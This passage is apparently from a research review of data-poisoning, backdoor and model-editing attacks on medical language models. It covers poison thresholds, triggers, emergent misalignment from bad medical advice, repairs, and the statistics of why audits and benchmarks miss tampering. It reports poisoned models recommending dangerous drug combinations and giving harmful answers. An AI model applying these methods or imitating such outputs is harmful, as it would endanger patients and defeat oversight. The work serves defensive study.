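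Xia and colleagues give the poisoned share as 0.10 to 0.58 percent, which makes the attack seem smaller than it was. They count individual replies, and each poisoned dialogue in the table contains only one poisoned reply. Once added, 500 poisoned dialogues make up about 10 percent of all dialogues in the larger dataset and 17 percent in the smaller one. A reviewer reading a random sample would probably see several of them, but might not object to a counsellor suggesting an antidepressant to someone in despair.

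These results make it more credible that a hospital insider could slant a model's drug recommendations (scenario A2). The model made the recommendation in 44 to 69 percent of tests with 200 poisoned dialogues, as many as that insider might add. The comparison holds only if the hospital trains the model directly on the insider's answers. If the hospital instead uses the examples to train a reward model, the higher threshold that Rando and Tramèr found would still apply.

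### Bad advice on vaccines, drugs and tests

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2025) is the broadest medical study, covering prevention, treatment and diagnosis. The attacker in this study controls the whole training set, because they fine-tune the model themselves before passing it on to others.

The patient data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from the critical care units of a Boston hospital. The team selected 1,200 discharge notes and had GPT-4 shorten them. For each note and each task, they generated a sound answer and a harmful one. The harmful answers advised against a COVID-19 vaccine, added ibuprofen and warfarin to the patient's drugs, or ordered multiple scans regardless of need. The team fine-tuned models on 1,000 of the notes and tested them on the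 other 200.

The table compares matched clean controls, fine-tuned on sound answers, with poisoned models, fine-tuned on harmful ones. Each cell gives the percentage of test patients for whom each model made the recommendation, with the clean model first.

| Model | Vaccine | Dangerous drug combination | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 → 20.4 | 0.5 → 60.2 | 49.5 → 97.0 |
| GPT-4 | 99.5 → 2.5 | 1.0 → 77.1 | 19.9 → 77.1 |
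| Llama-3.3 70B | 100 → 12.9 | 5.5 → 94.5 | 36.3 → 100 |
| Llama-2 70B | 86.6 → 2.5 | 1.0 → 80.6 | 22.4 → 81.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | 93.5 → 2.0 | 0.5 → 80.1 | 19.4 → 85.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0 → 1.5 | 1.5 → 91.0 | 23.9 → 90.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 91.5 → 1.5 | 0.5 → 85.1 | 19.9 → 79.6 |
| PMC-Llama 13B (medical) | 88.6 → 2.5 | 1.5 → 74.1 | 23.9 → 84.6 |

With 200 test patients, many of these percentages could be off by about 7 points in either direction, but the changes are far larger than that. The clean controls were essential. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine to just 8 percent of patients, so a comparison with the untouched model would have hidden most of the damage.

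Yang and colleagues' figures are more mixed than their conclusions, which are that newer models are no more robust and that Llama-3.3 is more vulnerable than Llama-2. Llama-3.3 recommended the dangerous combination more often than any other model, but it and GPT-4o, the two newest in the table, kept more of their vaccine recommendations than the rest.

The poisoned models also gave plausible reasons for their advice. In some answers, they recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease and suggested MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models behaved similarly on 200 patient summaries from published articles, so the effect was not confined to one hospital's notes.

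However, the models gave harmful answers without any special cue. A pharmacist who asked one of them about drugs for a few patients would soon see it recommend ibuprofen with warfarin. The experiment shows how much fine-tuning can change medical advice, but it is weaker evidence on whether an attacker could keep the change hidden.

#### How much of the data had to be poisoned

The rates in the table come from fine-tuning on harmful answers alone. When the team mixed harmful and sound answers, every model they compared made more harmful recommendations as the share of harmful answers grew. This increase levelled off for CT scans and X-rays once about 75 percent of the examples were harmful, but continued for vaccines and ultrasounds. The GPT models were somewhat less affected than the Llama-2 models, and Llama-2 7B and 70B responded similarly despite a tenfold difference in size.

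Yang and colleagues infer that complex medical tasks need a higher concentration of poison than the general tasks in earlier research. This is hard to reconcile with the counselling experiment, where poisoning about a tenth of the dialogues was enough. The trigger probably explains most of the difference. Few of the clean counselling dialogues would have contained the trigger phrase, so little in the data contradicted the poisoned replies. In the mixtures of medical answers, every sound answer about vaccination counteracted the harmful ones. A supplier who controls a small part of a hospital's data is therefore more likely to succeed with a backdoor than with a general bias.

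#### Benchmark scores

The team tested the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on three standard benchmarks of medical questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, again with the clean model first and the poisoned one second.

| Fine-tuned on | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice | 81.9 → 78.9 | 73.6 → 69.9 | 64.3 → 62.3 |
| Drug advice | 80.8 → 80.2 | 73.1 → 71.7 | 67.7 → 61.2 |
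| Choice of tests | 80.2 → 81.5 | 72.4 → 72.7 | 61.6 → 64.3 |

Yang and colleagues describe the scores as being at the same level, which is slightly generous. The vaccine model lost 3.7 points on MedMCQA and the drug model lost 6.5 on PubMedQA, and given the standard errors, chance would not easily explain either drop. But a hospital could hardly use such a drop to detect manipulation, because the three clean models differ from one another by up to 6 points on PubMedQA, and the model that ordered unnecessary scans scored slightly higher than its clean control on all three benchmarks.

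#### Larger weights as a warning sign

The team also looked for traces of the attack in the model's weights, or parameters. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B on data with 0, 50 and 100 percent poisoned examples, training an adapter each time and leaving the original weights unchanged. The largest absolute values in the adapters' matrices tended to be higher the more poisoned examples the data contained. This may be because larger adjustments are needed to move a model away from what it has already learned.

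When the researchers scaled down the adapter's weights, unnecessary X-ray recommendations fell from 100 to 72 percent, but the other tasks improved less. They suggest that unusually large weights could help identify a poisoned model, but acknowledge that it is difficult to judge whether weights are large without a baseline. A hospital that receives a fine-tuned model has no clean version for comparison. The demonstration used poison shares of 50 and 100 percent, so it does not show whether a few hundred bad examples among thousands of good ones would cause a detectable change in the weights.

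### Two earlier experiments

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) studied BioGPT, a biomedical model built on the GPT-2 architecture. They fine-tuned one version on 65,000 de-identified notes about breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. To poison the models, they trained them on fluent answers that a commercial language model had written to include a wrong treatment. With an oncologist's advice, they prepared 44 test questions about treatment and side effects, then added synonyms to expand them to 1,936 question-and-answer pairs.

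In one example, the poisoned model recommended mesna for diarrhoea, when the correct answer was loperamide. Mesna protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy, and the model described this effect before claiming that the drug reduced diarrhoea. Das and colleagues call mesna a "trigger word", but it is the word they wanted in the answer, not a cue in the question, so this was not a backdoor in the usual sense.

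The wrong treatments appeared far more often in the poisoned models' answers than in the clean models', and automatic measures of text quality did not reveal the problem. The poisoned model's answers had an average perplexity of 22, compared with 39 for the clean model's, so the poisoned text was, if anything, smoother. The paper does not report how many poisoned examples the team used, so it shows that the attack can work but not how much poisoned data it would require.

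The other experiment, from Lyu's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, did use a trigger. Its method, BadCLM, attacks models that predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. Lyu trained four models on clinical notes from 14,068 hospital stays in MIMIC-III. All four belong to the BERT family, which can sort text into categories but is not designed to write answers. In the poisoned examples, he inserted a meaningless string of letters as the trigger and changed the recorded outcome.

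On notes without the trigger, the backdoored models predicted deaths about as well as the clean ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The AUC was 0.77 for the clean BERT model and 0.76 for the backdoored one, and 0.79 for both versions of ClinicalBERT. With the trigger, the four models gave the attacker's chosen prediction in 88 to 91 percent of cases.

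The attack worked about equally well in both directions, but the more telling result is that the trigger made the model predict death for about 90 percent of survivors. Making it predict survival for patients who died is weaker evidence, because about 88 percent of the test patients survived, and a model that predicts survival for nearly everyone will miss many deaths without any backdoor. BadCLM also required more than access to the data. Lyu altered the training procedure so that parts of the model would concentrate on the trigger, which a vendor could do but a supplier of clinical notes could not.

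### Changing a medical fact in the model file

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, edited a model directly rather than poisoning its training data. Their method relies on the finding that certain layers of a language model behave somewhat like a lookup table. These layers take the model's internal representation of a subject, such as insulin, and return associated information, such as its use against high blood sugar. They picked one such layer and calculated how to change its weights so that the same subject would produce a false statement. The change affected about 1.1 percent of the model's weights.

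Researchers tested 1,025 false biomedical statements on four open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Meditron, which was adapted for medicine. Another language model wrote the test prompts, and a doctor who checked 50 of the entries judged 47 fully consistent with the intended falsehood. After an edit, the probability of the correct completion fell and that of the false one rose sharply, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. One model was edited to say that nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, treats high blood sugar, and it repeated the claim in several other contexts.

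The models' perplexity on ordinary text did not change. Han and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the false statements, but direct editing was more successful and disturbed unrelated answers less. In a further test, they made edits based on 1,048 false statements related to US medical licensing exam questions. The altered Llama 3 model gave a different answer from the original 36 percent of the time. This figure does not show how much accuracy the model lost, because a different answer is not always wrong. The main experiment measured the effect of each falsehood separately, so it is less clear how many a single model could hold before its general performance suffered.

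Direct editing requires control of the model file but no training data. It poses the same supply problem as poisoned data because in both cases the hospital receives a model that someone else has prepared. Han and colleagues describe how groups that fine-tune an open model often upload the result for others. An edited fact could therefore enter at several points.

Das and colleagues describe how the makers of PoisonGPT edited an open model to spread misinformation and published it on the platform Hugging Face in 2023 to show how users might be fooled. Comparing the file's digital fingerprint with that of the original developer's file would reveal such a change, provided the developer's own copy was sound.

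### Backdoors in shared components

Hospitals and researchers also exchange much smaller files that adapt a model to a particular task. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied learned prompts for models that match medical images with text descriptions in *BAPLe++*. A learned prompt is a short sequence of numbers produced by training, not typed by a user. The developer attaches it without changing the model itself, so checking the main model file would not expose a manipulated prompt.

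The attacker might offer to train a prompt on a hospital's data, or post a ready-made one online. Khan and colleagues used 32 images per diagnostic category and poisoned 5 percent of them, which is one or two images per category. The trigger was a small patch in the corner of the image, combined with noise too faint for people to see. On a set of chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19, one model with the poisoned prompt classified 81 percent of ordinary images correctly, compared with 82 percent with a clean prompt. When the trigger was present, it gave the attacker's chosen diagnosis 99.6 percent of the time. Besides planting the prompt, the attacker has to add the trigger to each image they want misclassified.

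The researchers then moved the poisoned prompts and triggers to other models without adjusting them. The success rate of a backdoor trained on MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, fell by less than 10 percentage points on BioMedCLIP, a more general medical model, but transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Transfer between two models for tissue samples varied with the dataset. On one dataset, the backdoor transferred almost perfectly, but ordinary accuracy fell considerably, which could alert the user. A shared component can therefore carry a backdoor between institutions that use different models, but an attacker cannot rely on this happening.

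Khan and colleagues also tried to repair the prompts. They trained a new prompt on a small clean dataset while pushing it away from the suspect prompt. This cut the attack's success rate from 99.6 to 5.1 percent in the COVID-19 example, but only from 96 to 67 percent on one set of tissue images.

These models classify images, so the results apply only indirectly to systems that answer health questions. The closest equivalent for a chat model is an adapter like the one Yang and colleagues trained. When several hospitals train a model jointly, the merged model is another shared component. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) considers an attacker who runs the merging. In its medical example, the model recommends a particular clinic whenever a patient ends a question by asking for a clinic.

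### How far the results carry over to current models

| Study | Access needed | Amount of data | Models tested | Effect | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Contributing dialogues | 100 to 500 poisoned dialogues, added to 2,382 or 4,759 | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B | Names an antidepressant in 8 to 92% of triggered tests | Ordinary counselling scores barely change |
| Yang and colleagues | Control of the fine-tuning set | 1,000 notes, up to 100% with poisoned answers | Eight models, from 7B to GPT-4o | Dangerous drug combination for 60 to 95% of patients | Obvious if someone asks about the task; small changes on benchmarks |
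| Das and colleagues | Contributing fine-tuning examples | Number not given | BioGPT | Wrong treatments in answers about breast cancer | Text quality does not reveal it |
| Lyu | Data and training procedure | 14,068 hospital stays, poison share not given | Four BERT-type models | Attacker's prediction in 88 to 91% of triggered cases | Little change in AUC |
| Han and colleagues | Model file | None | Four models, 6B to 8B | False facts become more likely than before | Perplexity does not change |
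| Khan and colleagues | Training or publishing a prompt | 32 images per category, 5% poisoned | Four image-text models | Attacker's diagnosis in 82 to 100% of triggered cases | Accuracy mostly close to normal |

The Llama 3 and Qwen2 results are the most directly useful to a hospital that runs a small open model on its own computers, because such a hospital could well fine-tune a model of similar size in much the same way.

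The best evidence on large commercial models comes from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of both from April and May 2024 through Microsoft's Azure service, which evidently accepted the harmful medical answers as training data. Providers may screen such data more strictly now, and none of the medical studies tested later generations of models.

Size alone does not appear to offer much protection. Llama-2 7B and 70B responded similarly to poisoned data, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were more vulnerable. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed was nearly constant in fine-tuning too, and *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that this held for both open and closed models. It is therefore prudent to assume that a few hundred examples can plant a backdoor in a current model during fine-tuning. The exact success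 rates are much less likely to carry over to current models, since even models of the same generation differed by 20 points or more in the counselling experiment.

The older experiments are weaker evidence about today's models. BioGPT and the BERT models are far less capable than current systems, and a backdoor that flips a prediction of whether a patient will live or die is simpler than one that has to produce convincing advice. Han and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to models with more than 10 billion parameters. When a vendor keeps the model file on its own servers, outsiders cannot edit it without breaking in, so for commercial models direct editing is mainly a risk from intruders and employees.

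## Can training on bad medical advice damage a model beyond medicine?

The fine-tuning attacks described so far aimed at particular answers, such as advice against a vaccine. But bad examples on one subject can also make a model give harmful answers on other subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

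Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can cause the same effect. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes models that gave harmful answers about relationships, gender roles and politics after such fine-tuning.

### Models trained on bad medical advice

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Their medical dataset has about 7,000 questions, each with a bad answer and a correct one. They tested the models with eight open-ended questions, and GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether it respects people's safety and interests) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

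All three kinds of advice caused misalignment more often than insecure code did, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). The models were as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and those with 14 billion could reach a misalignment rate of 40 percent while remaining almost entirely coherent. That figure is not specific to medicine, and *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) notes that financial advice had the strongest effect. For medical advice, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 360 of 1,344 answers (27 percent) to prompts on other subjects were misaligned.

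A team at OpenAI published a larger set of experiments in the same month, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, and three answers to each question. One answer was correct, one was obviously wrong (telling someone never to see a doctor, for instance), and one was subtly wrong, with more technical detail.

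The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it with 44 prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Models trained on wrong health answers became significantly misaligned, whereas matched clean controls did not. Across the subjects, subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage on average than obviously wrong ones, and subtle errors are harder to catch by reading the data.

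Wrong advice on the other subjects caused about as much misalignment as wrong health advice did, so the result probably doesn't come from a model merely repeating the wrong health answers it had learned on the prompts that concern health, which are about ten of the 44. When a user asked for ten ways to get money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance listed robbing a bank first.

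Wang and colleagues also found the effect without giving the model any bad answers to copy. They had o3-mini, a reasoning model, write its own answers and trained it by rewarding the inaccurate ones. Dishonest ratings of a model's answers might therefore do similar damage, although the model in the health version of this experiment never learned its task as fully as the models in the other versions.

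### How much bad advice it takes

Wang and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad data to find the point at which misalignment appears. It appeared once 25 percent of the examples were subtly wrong health answers, compared with 75 percent for insecure code.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o but interpreted it inconsistently. Their graphs show a noticeable effect on moral alignment in health only when more than 75 percent of the data is wrong, yet in their discussion they warn of a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers at 10 to 25 percent. The threshold for medical data is therefore uncertain. The lowest share of wrong data that has clearly produced the effect in a test is 25 percent.

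That is well above the roughly 10 percent that was enough to create a backdoor in Xia and colleagues' counselling experiment. The hospital insider in scenario A2, whose share of the data stays below 25 percent, would probably slant the drug recommendations without causing obvious misalignment elsewhere.

However, these thresholds come from ordinary test questions, and Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that such questions can miss the damage. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but the rate was 22 percent when the prompt also asked for a format resembling the code examples. If bad medical data has the same effect, a share below 25 percent could still cause misalignment that appears only in certain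 contexts.

### Reversing the damage

Further training on good examples removes much of the misalignment, and sometimes very little is enough. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then gave it 35 more training steps with four good examples in each. Secure code reduced the misalignment to 0.1 percent, and correct health advice to 0.5 percent.

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, tested ways to repair a model damaged by bad medical advice. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 6,849 bad medical answers and as many ordinary chat examples, then sampled 20 answers to each of 56 questions. The original model gave misaligned answers less than 1 percent of the time. The table shows the rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning, averaged over three runs. The first five rows cover changes to the data before training, and the last three cover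 brief extra training of the damaged model.

| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Delete a quarter of the bad answers | 26.8% |
| Correct a quarter of the bad answers | 19.5% |
| Delete half of the bad answers | 26.3% |
| Correct half of the bad answers | 14.1% |
| Extra training on ordinary chat | 14.9% |
| Extra training on corrected versions of bad answers | 2.4% |
| Extra training on correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |

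Deleting half of the bad answers lowered their share of the data from a half to a third, but misalignment hardly changed. This may be partly because Epifano kept the length of training constant, so the model was trained on the remaining bad answers more often. Correcting the same answers reduced misalignment much more, and he found the same advantage with Gemma 4, a newer open model with 12 billion parameters.

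The extra training used 1,712 examples, and correct answers to new questions worked as well as corrected answers to the original ones. A hospital that suspects its model has been poisoned could therefore try to repair it without finding the poisoned examples. The repair was incomplete, though, because the model's medical answers still scored 10 to 13 points (out of 100) lower for quality than the original model's.

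Some reports of very fast reversal warrant more caution. Rao and colleagues at first saw a model trained on risky financial advice recover after 40 good examples. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the team matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They mention similar trends with medical advice but give no figures. This objection applies less to Epifano's result because he had the corrections written to roughly the same length as the bad answers.

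Good examples may also hide some of the misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless conversations, after which it passed the usual test. With a prompt resembling the original code examples, it still gave misaligned answers 0.4 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Epifano did not check for this hidden misalignment, so his 2.4 percent may be too low for prompts that resemble the bad medical data.

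### Why the damage might spread

Wang and colleagues trace the effect to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains and people who give terrible advice as a joke. Representing such a character helps the model predict wrong answers, so fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens that representation. This also makes the character's other behaviour more likely.

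They looked for these representations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many components, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. From 2.1 million components, they selected 1,000 that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then narrowed these to the ten that influenced misalignment most. The most influential was usually active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona".

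When the researchers strengthened this component in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. Weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the component and observed the result. The component also became more active when just 5 percent of the health examples were wrong, a level at which the test questions did not yet reveal any misalignment.

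Bad medical data may teach a model to act like a careless character rather than an evil one. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) examined which words in the training answers changed the model most. In a Llama model, these were more often expressions of unwarranted certainty than medical terms. Leaving the most influential words out of the training signal reduced misalignment 23-fold in Llama and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while leaving out an equal number of random words had no effect.

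It is still unclear why a model doesn't learn to be wrong only about medicine. Epifano cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which a model did learn the narrow behaviour, but only when training also penalised it for departing from its earlier output. Without the penalty, training favoured the broad change, which was more stable and efficient. On this account, the behaviour spreads beyond medicine as a by-product of how training finds solutions, whatever the character involved.

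#### Closeness to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model adopts an evil character. They took 822 prompts from real conversations and used the original model's internal representation to measure how close each was to the fine-tuning questions. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect relationship). The pattern did not appear when they simply instructed a model to play an evil character.

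They also found that presenting the same content as code instead of conversation, or the reverse, reduced misalignment by about half on average. In one model, the internal change caused by bad medical advice closely resembled the change caused by financial advice (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical) but had almost nothing in common with the change caused by insecure code (−0.04). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can predict which questions will later produce misaligned answers.

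These results make it unlikely that one evil character explains every case. They fit better with the model imitating a careless adviser, mostly when someone asks for advice, since medical and financial data did cause similar changes. If fine-tuning changes the model's character, the harm could appear almost anywhere, but if similarity to the training data matters most, it should be worst on questions that resemble the bad examples.

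### Larger and newer models

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how common the effect is in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). Training on insecure code made only 2 of 12 open models consistently misaligned, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12. Their test consists of 240 unfinished sentences, many about harm and safety, which they acknowledge overlap with the content of reckless medical advice. On a separate test of truthfulness, 7 of the 12 models trained on that advice got worse, which is probably a fairer indication of how often the damage spreads.

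Models trained on insecure code usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early was a remedy. Early stopping failed for bad medical advice. Misalignment appeared, on average, after models had learned about 39 percent of the task, and early stopping could not prevent it in any model without losing more than a tenth of the task performance. Misalignment from medical advice was also more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.90 between size and severity.

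An overall misalignment rate is a poor guide to the kind of harm a model might cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous content. It excluded items on the subject of the fine-tuning data and compared the results with matched clean controls. Models with nearly the same overall rate sometimes behaved very differently, so two medical models with a misalignment rate of 27 percent could pose different risks to patients.

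The medical experiments include some fairly recent open models but not the most capable commercial models of 2026. No published test appears to have used a model already tuned for medicine. Earlier medical training may not protect a model. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became about as misaligned with prior safety training as without it. In Epifano's experiments, the correct answers that helped came alongside the bad ones or after them.

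### A patient in crisis

No published study seems to have fine-tuned a model on false advice about a single drug and then tested how it responds to someone in crisis, so the risk described here is an inference. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to answer questions about an antidepressant, and someone has altered a quarter of the training answers to play down the drug's side effects. The model might then also respond carelessly, or even cruelly, to a user who mentions wanting to die, and an audit limited to questions about the drug would miss this.

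Both explanations of emergent misalignment make this plausible. A reckless character would be dangerous to someone in distress, and a plea for help is fairly close to a request for medical advice. Four of Wang and colleagues' 44 prompts imitate vulnerable users, including one whose partner has abandoned her and who thinks she is pregnant, but the overall score combines these with the other 40. The same team found that a GPT-4o without safety training sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users before they trained it on any bad advice. That behaviour had a different cause, but it shows that a model can fail people in crisis without being generally misaligned.

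The inference is weaker for a hospital that fine-tunes on many subjects. The experiments used bad advice from across medicine, whereas false answers about one drug would be a small part of such a hospital's data. In the closest analogy, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Twenty percent of them, all for fish or seafood, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

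By the same logic, a model trained on false answers about one drug might respond normally to most people in crisis but dangerously to those who mention the drug. Someone taking an antidepressant could easily mention it when asking for help. An auditor would therefore need to ask about the drug and also mention it in conversations about other things.

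## Would tests before use reveal a manipulated model?

An auditor who knows that someone has tampered with the data on one antidepressant can question the model about that drug. A hospital choosing a model normally doesn't know which topics to check and may not suspect manipulation, so it depends on general tests. In the vaccine experiment by Alber and colleagues, the poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

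### Why benchmark scores hardly change

Benchmarks cover many medical topics with few questions on each, so they seldom test a few altered facts. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 1,800 documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left, with matching errors about the nearby ribs and kidney. They trained a matched control on the same number of documents with correct anatomy. On all 12 questions about the spleen's position, the control preferred the correct answer and the poisoned model preferred the false one.

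The researchers then gave both models MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including anatomy and medicine. Only six of the questions mention the spleen, and two ask where it is. The poisoned model answered both correctly, which suggests that a model can answer falsely under one wording and correctly under another.

The poisoned model's overall accuracy was 69.3 percent, down from 77.4 percent before this training. Its accuracy fell by 16 points in anatomy and 9 in college medicine. The clean control, trained on truthful documents, fell almost as far, to 69.6 percent overall, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two models. In anatomy, the control answered 84 of 135 questions correctly, one fewer than the poisoned model. Further training on a narrow subject tends to make a model forget other material, so a tester could easily mistake such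 losses for signs of poisoning.

A benchmark is even less likely to expose a backdoor, because its questions don't contain the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the models' accuracy on general tasks barely fell. Some models' scores on a truthfulness benchmark did shift noticeably, which might alert a tester who has a clean version of the model for comparison.

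### How many questions would it take?

Suppose a defect shows up on a fraction p of the questions a tester might ask. If the tester draws n questions independently at random, each one misses the defect with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one question reveals the defect is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of questions affected | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 3,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
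|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| None, because the trigger never occurs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same formula applies when a test finds no defective answers. If about 3,000 answers are all free of the defect, the tester can rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, because at that rate a test of 3,000 questions would produce no defective answers only about 5 percent of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers without the defect.

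These are best-case figures because they assume that the tester recognises the bad answer. Good medical models still get many benchmark questions wrong, so one more wrong answer would look like the others. The clean versions of GPT-4o that Yang and colleagues tested missed nearly 20 percent of one set of medical questions. The total score is also unlikely to reveal the defect. A defect on 1 question in 1,000 lowers the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, while the standard error for a model that scores 80 percent on 1,000 questions is about 1.3 points.

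Asking more relevant questions can help more than asking a larger number of questions. A defect that affects 1 in 10,000 general medical questions might affect 1 in 20 questions about blood thinners, in which case 60 questions about blood thinners would have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. But testers would have difficulty knowing which topic to choose. Even 1,000 drugs form almost 500,000 pairs, and a tester cannot try each pair in every kind of patient.

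When the trigger is a patient feature, a test has to include patients with that feature to reveal the manipulation. The model in the earlier example calls warfarin and ibuprofen a safe combination only for care-home residents. If 1 in 500 test cases involves the two drugs and 1 in 50 involves a care home (both invented figures), about 1 in 25,000 involves both, provided the two are unrelated. A test of 1,000 cases would then have a 4 percent chance of including one. A very large test might include a trigger made of ordinary clinical details, but it would almost never include a nonsense string that the attacker made up.

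### Correct answers and wrong decisions

Even a test question about the manipulated fact can give a false picture of how a model will use that fact. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a geography game rather than clinical decisions. They further trained eight open models on text with 1,000 added statements about the capital of each target country. The statements for the poisoned models used no trigger and named a false capital, such as Berlin for France, while those for the matched clean controls named the true one.

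The game uses eight cards, each naming a city. One is the true capital, one is the false capital and six are distractors. The model doesn't see the cards. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. The rule can correct for one wrong answer. The choice of card can therefore change only if the model's answers change.

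The table gives the results in percent, with the clean control first where there are two figures.

| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly (poisoned) | False capital picked in the game | True capital picked in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
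| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. In the game, they picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than their controls. An auditor who relied on direct questions would therefore overestimate how often the falsehood determined the decision.

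The auditor would also overlook wrong answers other than the false capital. Every poisoned model picked the true capital less often than its control, and many of the extra mistakes were unrelated cities. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26 points, while its choices of the false capital rose by 10. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the rule may select a third city.

#### Facts that passed the direct question

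With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the two smallest Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three training runs). An audit would have passed these facts. Yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the 0.5B model switched from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of the 18 in which the 1.5B model did. Between two clean models, the corresponding numbers of switches averaged only 3 and 1.5. In the 0.5B model, the preference for the true capital had almost disappeared.

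Recording how strongly a model prefers the correct answer, instead of just a pass or fail, may not solve this. Tian and Rizoiu found no consistent relationship between the strength of the preference and the number of changed decisions, although they had only 11 countries per run to compare.

Some automated tests may also make a model look more truthful than it is, because they compare the probabilities it gives to two possible answers without checking what it writes. In three model families, some written answers named the false capital even though the true one had the higher probability. No written answer named the true capital when the false one had the higher probability.

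#### A story without its number

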